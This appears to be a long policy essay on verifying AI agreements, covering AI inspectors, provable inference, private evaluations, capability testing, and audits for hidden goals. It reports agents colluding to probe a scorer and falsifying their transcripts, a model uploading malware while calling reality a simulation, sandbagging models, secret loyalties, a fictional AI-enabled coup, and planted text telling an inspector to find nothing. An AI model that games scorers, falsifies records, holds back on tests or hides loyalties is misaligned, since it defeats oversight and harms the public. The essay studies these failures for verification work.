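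Hausenloy and Li built a simple AI inspector from Claude that could tell training from inference and judge a model's size using readings such as power use and temperature. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a thousand replies would reveal at most 250 bytes. That is far too little to steal a model but could be enough to learn which training methods the developer uses.

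The inspector's judgement may be a bigger problem than its memory. A developer could plant text in its files instructing the inspector to find nothing wrong. Each government would also suspect an inspector that the other had trained, since it might have a secret loyalty. Each could bring its own inspector and accept only verdicts on which both inspectors agreed, but a cheat could then prevent a finding by deceiving just one of the inspectors. The clusters in Cankaya's sealed room have the same weakness, so the parties would have to treat frequent disagreement as a reason to inspect more closely.

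### FlashProve

For inference, cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room, because it could let a verifier check the developer's work without handling any of its secrets. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

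The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After answering a question, it produces a proof that the committed weights turn that question into that answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

A simpler trick shows how to check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that table A times table B equals table C. The checker generates a random column of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. FlashProve uses similar but more elaborate tests and also hides the weights. It chooses the tests with hash functions, which turn data into unpredictable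 numbers, so the provider cannot prepare for them.

Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
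| Equipment for making proofs | One H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of making proofs | 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 for one request at a time |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds using 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds using one |
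| Overhead | About 72 times the chip time of ordinary processing, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds when it works in batches.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times would still make it impractical to prove every answer, but a verifier could request proofs for a random sample chosen after the provider had committed to all its answers. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove 3,000 answers, enough to limit the false share to about 0.1%, in under eight hours. That amount of computation is already manageable for requests of this length.

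The bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves a different calculation from the one providers normally perform. It works with whole numbers and always checks for the model's most likely next token, while commercial systems use decimal numbers with rounding and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when the researchers compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number version of the model, none matched its top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check unless it served the whole-number version. FlashProve can also accept answers that deviate within set limits, but passing that looser test does not show how the provider produced the text.

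Song, an independent researcher, tries to prove the ordinary calculation instead. The provider's software runs as usual and records its intermediate results, and the proof tests a random sample of them, allowing for rounding errors. By default, a provider could skip almost half of the work undetected. Lowering that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much computing. So far, the method has been most fully demonstrated on small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

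The mismatch could also leak information. Song points out that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from making a proof, the failures depend on numbers hidden inside the model. Someone who sent enough questions and noted which ones failed could learn something about those numbers. Infobae reports that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof might also reveal something about the weights, and that Anthropic did not address this problem in the first version. FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture. It works only on models that, like Maverick, use a fraction of their weights for each token, and it cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain.

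Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol has the required security properties. But Help Net Security notes that the research paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code are three separate versions, and that Anthropic does not promise they match. The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee, and because it handles the weights, a mistake in it could expose them.

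The check can take much less computation if users are willing to do some of the work. In *Maverick* (2026), which is not named after Meta's model, the provider only runs ordinary inference, and the user's computer does the checking. For Llama 4, the user has to store 3.3 GB of data. More than half of that is the table that turns tokens into numbers. This table is part of the model, so a developer that wanted to keep all of its weights secret could not use the scheme as it stands.

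Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only which model answered. The developer could have trained that model in a forbidden run, on prohibited data or with a secret loyalty, and the proof would look the same. The proof also wouldn't show what the other chips in the building were doing. Ticong adds that the customer must get the commitment from someone trustworthy, because a dishonest provider could commit to the cheaper model. Under an international agreement, the verifier could keep a list of commitments to approved models.

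Researchers would like to extend such proofs to training. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proving how much computation a training run used. Producing these proofs would first have to take far less computation. If proving a training step took 70 times as much computation as the step itself, proving 3% of a run would take about twice as much computation as the whole run.

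### Who checks a private test?

In an evaluation, the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Google DeepMind (2026) ran a pilot in August that put the model and the questions together inside a protected machine, so that neither side saw the other's material.

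Harack and colleagues ask who would check an evaluation that is private in this way. The developer cannot tell whether the questions are fair, or whether some are meant to make the model reveal its confidential instructions, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the developer supplied the right model. A third party could examine both the questions and the model, but it would then know both secrets.

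Cryptography can solve part of this. A proof like FlashProve's could confirm that the developer serves the public the same model that was tested. The evaluator could commit to its questions beforehand and publish them once it stopped using them, so other experts could judge whether they were fair. But that judgement might come months after the verifier had acted on the result, and some questions, such as those about biological weapons, might never be safe to publish. For those, the two sides would have to agree on a small group of reviewers they both trusted.

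### What harmless reports reveal over time

A verifier can learn a great deal from reports that seem to contain nothing secret. In 2018 people noticed that a map published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases. The map showed the routes of millions of runs and bicycle rides without names, but in some deserts almost everyone recording their exercise was a foreign soldier.

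Simple subtraction can also reveal secrets. Suppose five companies report only their combined computing, and the total falls from a million chips to 800,000 in a month when one of them is known to have paused its training. Anyone can then estimate that the company had been using about 200,000 chips. A verifier could also work out the size of a training run by repeatedly asking whether it was larger than a certain amount. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can narrow it about a thousandfold.

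Even fingerprints can reveal secrets. The number of fingerprints leaving a data centre shows how busy it is, so a rival might notice unusual activity at a site that an army uses. Sending fingerprints at a constant rate would hide this. A verifier that suspects certain traffic contained a known file could also calculate the expected fingerprint and check whether it matches. Encrypting the traffic or mixing secret random numbers into each fingerprint would prevent that.

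Most other remedies make the reports less useful. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rounded its reported work over 100 days to the nearest 10% of what it could complete, the error could reach 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 17 times the upper limit on training runs in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. Delaying the reports would protect current projects but would also delay the discovery of a violation.

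Inspected parties should at least be able to see everything the verifier has collected about them. They could then work out what a rival might deduce from it and object before the next report, and they would have some evidence if the verifier misused the information. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed its members to fly over each other's territory with cameras, gave the country being photographed a right to copies of the pictures. Cankaya's splitters give the inspected party a copy of everything that leaves the tap or the sealed room. A cheat could also study the copies to learn what the verifier looks for, but this would help little if the verifier chose its samples at random.

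### Tests with planted secrets

The sealed room is small enough to build and attack now. The organisers of a test could hide a random 256-bit password in a model's data. One team, playing a dishonest verifier, would supply a tap and a cluster and could tamper with both however it liked. A second team, playing the developer, would try to stop the password from getting out. If the first team could leak only one bit with each deliberate fault, it would need up to 256 faults, and the second team should notice long before that. In a second round, the developer team would try to run a forbidden model without the verifier team noticing.

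Researchers should test FlashProve and its successors on ordinary commercial software, with conversations of realistic length, and offer prizes to anyone who forges a proof or recovers some of the hidden weights. For checks on training, the most useful experiment would be to put splitters on the fastest links in a working data centre and measure how often the splitters cause errors.

A company could volunteer a year of its records to test what routine reports reveal. Outside analysts would receive reports at several levels of detail and try to deduce when the company began its largest training run, how big the next model was and who its main customers were. Other analysts would search the same reports for violations that the organisers had inserted. If some level of detail exposed most of the violations but few of the company's secrets, governments would have a reasonable starting point for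 negotiations. If every level that exposed the violations also exposed the secrets, governments would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, and would need something like the sealed room before they could agree.

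## Can an outside body establish what a model can do?

A verifier could account for every FLOP in a training run and still not know whether the resulting model can hack into a bank or help someone make a biological weapon. To find out, the verifier has to test the model. A report that the model cannot do these things depends on five assumptions: the testers had the right model, nobody interfered with the test or its scoring, the testers used enough tools and effort to bring out the model's full abilities, the results predict what the model will do in use, and nobody has changed the model since. If each assumption had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be only 59%.

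### Authenticating the test

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for an evaluation that one government could accept from another. The verifier must be sure it is testing the right model, both sides must be able to keep their secrets, and the test must measure the property the verifier is concerned about.

To meet the first two conditions, they would run the test inside a machine sealed by confidential computing. The chip's signed certificate would cover the weights as well as the code, so inspectors could compare it with a certificate from where the model is in use. Re-execution could also link the weights to a declared training run.

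Requiring the released model to match the tested one exactly is often impractical, because developers keep adjusting a model while outsiders test it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Scher and Thiergart propose that developers keep a secure record of every change, so that a verifier could confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even a slight difference could matter, because a few training examples can insert a backdoor. The verifier should therefore also repeat some of the tests on the released model, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as another way to check that it is the same one.

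If the chips are not secure enough, inspectors could repeat a sample of the tests or watch the developer's staff run them. Intelligence agencies could also look for signs that a state is using a much more capable model than the one it offered for testing. Scher and Thiergart expect such signs to be visible if the state uses the model in its economy or army, but perhaps not if it uses the model for AI research or hacking.

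They regard the first two conditions as fairly narrow technical problems, although replacing insecure chips could take years. The third needs long-term scientific work. It also conflicts somewhat with the sealed machine, because a good tester may want to retrain the model or follow up a surprising answer, but the machine runs only code that both sides approved in advance.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

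A model that finds a serious flaw in a program during a fair test can clearly find such flaws, but one that finds nothing might have succeeded if the testers had kept going. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts. A tester who made ten attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, but a criminal who made 100 would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Testers often have to stop early. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days to study a model instead of weeks, and have to share a connection that limits how many questions they can ask. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A developer that wants a low score may therefore be able to get one without cheating, by giving testers too little time.

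High scores can also mislead, because a model may have learned the answers in training. Testers can avoid this with new questions, but these are becoming expensive. One evaluation company was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

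When a verifier tests a model repeatedly, it should judge a dangerous ability by the model's best result, because an attacker can keep trying, and a safeguard by its worst result. A safeguard that works 98% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once in 35 uses.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model got credit for a question only if it was right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the question. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the drop may be larger than it would be for everyday questions. Still, it shows that one good result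 is weak evidence that a model will behave the same way next time.

A low score also becomes less reliable with age. After the test, users may find better instructions for the model, connect it to new tools, give it more computing time for each answer or train it further. The verifier can test only with the methods available at the time, and cannot know how much they will improve over the next year.

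### Models that hold back

A low score may also result from sandbagging, by the developer or by the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice it.

One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they did badly on certain tests despite having the ability to do better. They did well if the question contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which did not know which versions were sandbagging, had 160 hours of staff time to find them. It could question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three of the remaining models.

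The evaluators then had another 80 hours, and this time they could train the models on correct answers to the test questions. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the evaluators could not use the improvement to tell which models were sandbagging.

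This is encouraging for a verifier that only needs to know what a model can do, because the verifier can train the model first and use the higher score, whatever the reason for the rise. However, the developer has to let the verifier train the model, and the verifier needs correct answers to train it on. Training on other kinds of question did not work. If the worry is that a model can do something no human expert can, the verifier may not have those answers.

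Taylor and colleagues warn that a password is an artificial way to hide an ability and may be unusually easy to undo. A model that reasoned about whether to hold back might be easier to catch if it wrote its reasoning down, or harder if it resisted the training. One team of evaluators and a handful of models are also too few to estimate how often such methods would fail.

### Agents that studied their scorer

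A model can also interfere with the test. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board.

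Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for records of other runs of the benchmark. They seem to have been more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their work because they expected the scorer to read them, though OpenAI had not set up that check.

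METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what they had done. All the cases METR found were small trials and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A verifier that relies on transcripts should therefore keep a second record somewhere the agents cannot reach.

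The AI agents that did much of METR's analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected any.

The incident also shows why testing agents one at a time can underestimate what they can do. Together, the agents reached several milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others useful information. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

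Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so this is only indirect evidence about what someone could achieve by combining different, weaker models. The same difficulty would arise, though, if a user divided a forbidden project into harmless-looking parts and gave each to a model that had passed its own test. Verifiers could test some likely combinations of models, but there are far too many to test them all.

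### When a model treats the world as a test

Evaluators also worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that changed how much a model reasoned about its situation. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they added reasoning about being tested. A reassuring result may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition of the test.

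In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly the opposite problem: models that did harm while describing the real world as a simulation. In four incidents during hacking exercises, Claude models had broken into outside systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the situation was not real, and it uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs, from which 15 systems installed it.

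Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. It then restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

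Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The improvement is probably real, but the percentages are hard to apply to the real world. In every harmful run the model wrote that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The AI system running the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

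Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the situation was real. The company has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

Outside evaluators also acknowledge the limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Testing is still useful. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence available about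 whether a model is safe.

### What deeper access adds

Testers with access to the weights can train the model on correct answers, the method that worked best against sandbagging. They can also restart it from any point in a transcript, as Anthropic did. METR could not do this after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved.

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity while it works. In the sandbagging game, simple programs that looked for signs of deception in this activity correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but also raised false alarms about honest models with odd habits. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5 only weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than its written reasoning implied. For now, evaluators can use internal activity to decide where to look, but it is poor proof by itself.

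More information can make a check worse. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The monitor, also an AI model, had accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Evaluators should judge a model's actions before reading its reasoning.

Training records can help explain a result. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which did exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An outsider who could only question the finished model could not have discovered this.

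Outsiders can also prompt a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. The company found the incident while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, selected more broadly, and found nothing else as serious.

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of what one person can achieve inside a company. The paper calls for such assessments to run continuously, because models and safeguards change so quickly.

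Even complete access would not let testers prove that a model lacks an ability. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to show that testing has drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

### Compute or capability as the trigger

These difficulties affect how governments should write the rules. An agreement could impose duties on a developer when a training run passes a certain number of FLOP or when the model shows a certain ability.

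| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| When it can apply | Before training starts | Once there is a model to test |
| What the verifier must establish | How much computation the developer used | What the model can do at its best |
| How a developer might evade it | Hide part of the run or report it as several smaller ones | Make the model sandbag or restrict the testers |
| What happens as methods improve | Dangerous models fall below the limit | The limit stays relevant, but the tests go out of date |

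Scher and Thiergart use compute in their example because the size of a training run is sometimes a reasonable proxy for risk, and because a verifier can divide verification into clear steps. But the proxy gets worse as compute requirements fall, and a compute limit also restricts large models that turn out to be harmless.

A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, but it may apply too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before anyone considers releasing it. The threshold must also be precise enough for a verifier to tell whether a model has crossed it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

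If crossing a capability threshold would bring restrictions, a developer also has little reason to draw out everything its model can do in testing, so the verifier would have to put in that effort itself.

Thresholds based on training compute and on test scores would probably work better together. A developer would have to admit testers during any large training run, and a high score would bring further restrictions. A low score would not remove the duties triggered by the size of the run. The verifier would then rely on tests mainly to show that a model has an ability, which tests do fairly well. It would also have to test some smaller models, chosen partly at random, because falling compute requirements will make some of them dangerous.

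### What would settle the question

Organisers could repeat the sandbagging game on a much larger scale, using many different methods to give some models hidden abilities and mixing them with honest models. Several teams of evaluators would examine the same models with different levels of access. One team might only be able to ask questions, while another had the weights and a third had both the weights and the training records. The results would show how much each kind of access helped. If a team examined 100 models with hidden abilities and missed none, its miss rate against those methods would probably be below 3%. The organisers would need a similar number of honest models to measure the rate of false accusations. They should also include abilities for which the evaluators have no correct answers, since the most successful method so far depends on having correct answers.

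To test whether evaluations predict behaviour in use, evaluators could write down what they expect a model to do and seal the forecast before the model is released. Six months later, someone else would compare the forecast with the developer's incident reports and a random sample of the model's work.

Organisers could also offer prizes to anyone who raised a model's score on a dangerous task well above what the evaluators had reported. Contestants would work in a secure building and could use new tools, further training or several models together. If they usually managed only small gains, governments could rely more on low scores. If they often turned a failing model into a capable one, a verifier would have to assume that any model it tested might soon do much more than the test had shown.

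## Can a developer's intentions be verified?

A developer whose model can break into banks' computers might plan to help banks repair their systems or to rob them, and the model's test scores would be the same either way.

Verifying a developer's intentions can mean finding out what its leaders privately plan, what the organisation is committed to regardless of who leads it, or what goals the developer has trained into its models.

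| Intention | Evidence that bears on it | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders plan | Private messages, testimony, instructions to staff and AI systems | Leaders can keep a plan to themselves or change it |
| What the organisation is committed to | Charter, contracts, budgets, past conduct | New leaders or owners can rewrite the rules |
| What goals the developer trains into its models | Training data and code, the weights, the models' behaviour | A model may act on a goal only in rare circumstances |

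Good evidence about one party's intentions may be useless for judging another's. A company could have honest leaders and an admirable charter while one of its engineers secretly trained a model to serve a foreign government.

### What a court could not settle

A lawsuit that ended in 2026 shows how hard it is to establish what leaders intended, even with their private papers. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, accused its leaders of breaking a promise to run it as a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes the documents that the judge cited. In September 2017 a board member emailed Musk that another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because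 that would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later.

Musk's lawyer took the court's ruling to confirm that there was substantial evidence of knowingly false assurances. The note could also come from someone who did not want to make a promise he might break. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI maintained that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

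Musk, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified during the three-week trial. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken a promise. The legal question was also narrower than the question of what the leaders had intended. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that it was whether their communications with Musk had created a formal charitable trust, and whether they had violated it.

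A verifier would rarely have this much evidence, and it would need an answer much sooner than nine years after the event. If leaders expected inspectors to read their private notes, they could also discuss anything sensitive in person, and the notes would become less informative.

An organisation's commitments are easier to check because many are in writing and outsiders can compare them with what it does. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have fallen short of promises to invest in safety, rushed products to market and suppressed whistleblowers. But written rules may not show who holds power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was back within days and two of the directors involved lost their seats. An inspector who read the company's rules a week earlier would have correctly reported that the board could remove him, but would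 have learned little about what would happen if it tried. A promise that outsiders can enforce, such as a contract with penalties, is better evidence because breaking it has consequences.

### Secret loyalties

A model's goals are more promising to inspect, because they leave some physical trace. The most worrying case is a secret loyalty to a particular person or group that someone has deliberately trained into the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* explains that such a loyalty can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one specific flaw into a program whenever it sees a password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help its beneficiary in every conversation, using its own judgement about how to do so.

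A model's favouritism does not prove that anyone intended it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model knowing who had made it. An outsider who saw only the model's answers could not have told whether xAI's explanation was true.

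*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that laws, customers and public criticism can deal with a loyalty a developer admits to, but not one that nobody knows about.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a secret loyalty could bring down a government. In its fictional scenario, the United States puts all frontier AI development under one project in 2030. The project's head, Dr Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he orders these systems to make every later model secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because their own AI is much weaker than the project's. The army buys drones and tanks that run on the models. When the president tries to escalate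 a conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

The scenario depends on AI far more capable than the models of 2025. Forethought thought that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would have been very difficult in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If research were automated, there would be no colleagues to notice. By the time an army inspected the models it was buying, the loyalty might already have passed through several generations of them. Reeves also had no plot when he took the job, so interviewing him on his first day would not have revealed one.

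Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the law should require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do otherwise, and a third party would verify those controls. The verifier would then have to judge how the company trained its models, which is easier than judging the chief executive's character.

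### What audits for hidden goals have found

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three open-weight models of different sizes a secret loyalty to a certain politician. When a user expressed extreme views that could help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, but in at most 1% when the researchers substituted a different politician.

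The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty in five ways, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 responses for each combination of method and model. Questions that did not draw on the politician's identity never exposed the loyalty, even when they described the circumstances that triggered it. When the questions named the politician, the detection rate across the three models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method.

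An automated auditor that held longer conversations could not reliably tell these models from the originals either. When it knew both the politician and the trigger, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so an auditor who acted on such answers would accuse innocent developers.

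A verifier could test a list of possible beneficiaries and triggers. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 100 triggers and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 2 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches prohibitively expensive. A search would also fail if the real beneficiary was not on the list.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 samples from each of several mixtures of harmful and ordinary data. When 12.5% of the mixture was harmful, five of the seven samples it rated most suspicious were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. These are small numbers, but a single harmful example is enough to start an investigation. The monitor could miss data that looks innocent, which other researchers have used to transfer traits to models. A dishonest developer could also hand over a copy of the data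 with the harmful examples removed. Re-execution could expose the false copy, but only if the verifier repeated the training steps that used the missing examples.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator made a correct guess in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue. For the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

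Tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse than the best conversational tools, so access to the weights does not guarantee a better audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. In an earlier exercise with human auditors, three of four teams found a hidden objective.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. Current audits can therefore expose a secret loyalty but cannot show that a model has none.

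### Asking the people who would know

A developer's staff may know things that no test of its models would reveal. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification include whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary espionage, which does not need the other side's consent.

In one proposed whistleblower programme, the developer would regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the verifier. All visits would last equally long, so the developer could not tell who had reported something. Employees would read the developer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' officials. Someone who knew of no violation could still notice that a declaration was false. The two sides would agree on the questions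 beforehand, and the developer could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had tried to learn trade secrets. To discourage invented accusations, the verifier would pay rewards only for reports it could confirm independently. Governments could also offer whistleblowers asylum.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person independently had a 5% chance of coming forward, the chance of at least one report would be 99% with 100 people but only 23% with five. A careful violator would also choose the five most loyal people. As AI takes over more research, fewer people will need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this training, but whoever removed it would be another potential whistleblower.

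Interviewers would look for contradictions between the accounts of people who had agreed to lie. Better lie detectors would make this more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because they are too open to abuse. A government could, for example, use them to question dissidents. This objection is a problem for Plan A, which relies partly on future lie detectors.

Even a good lie detector would produce many false accusations. Suppose 300 employees take a test that is right 90% of the time, and five of them know about a violation. The test would flag four or five of the people who know, along with about 30 innocent people. It would also be limited to what employees believed. Most would know whether they had worked on an undeclared training run, but few would know what the chief executive planned to do with the model next year.

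### Records of what leaders ask AI to do

A leader who replaces people with AI has fewer potential whistleblowers, but may leave better records. Reeves needed no human accomplices, but he had to give his AI systems an order. If the project had recorded every instruction in a log he could not alter, an auditor could have found the order.

*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programmes to catch disloyal insiders. Forethought adds that the security has to work against senior executives too. An auditor could pick changes to the training code at random and check who requested each one, what reason they gave and who approved it. An undisclosed change would be suspicious even if nobody yet knew what it did to the model.

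Such logs would also cover ordinary business, including legal advice and plans for new products. An AI inspector in a sealed room could search them to answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone had asked for a model to favour a named person, and report nothing else.

The logs would have to be complete. An executive could run a private copy of the model on chips outside the logging system, so the verifier would have to account for the chips too. AI systems might also tamper with the logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts.

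### Letting outsiders see the research

Cotra's experience at METR shows how little a developer's official answers may reveal. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that when METR prepared its report on four AI companies, it had to tie every question to a specific risk and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without having the blueprints.

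Plan A's total research transparency would let the public see almost everything a company's researchers can see. Cotra argues that outsiders would then not have to guess in advance which facts would matter.

Under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, American and Chinese monitors would record each step of training. Outsiders could use these records to check whether a company had misdescribed a model's goals. The supplement concludes that this "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties, unless the two governments collude.

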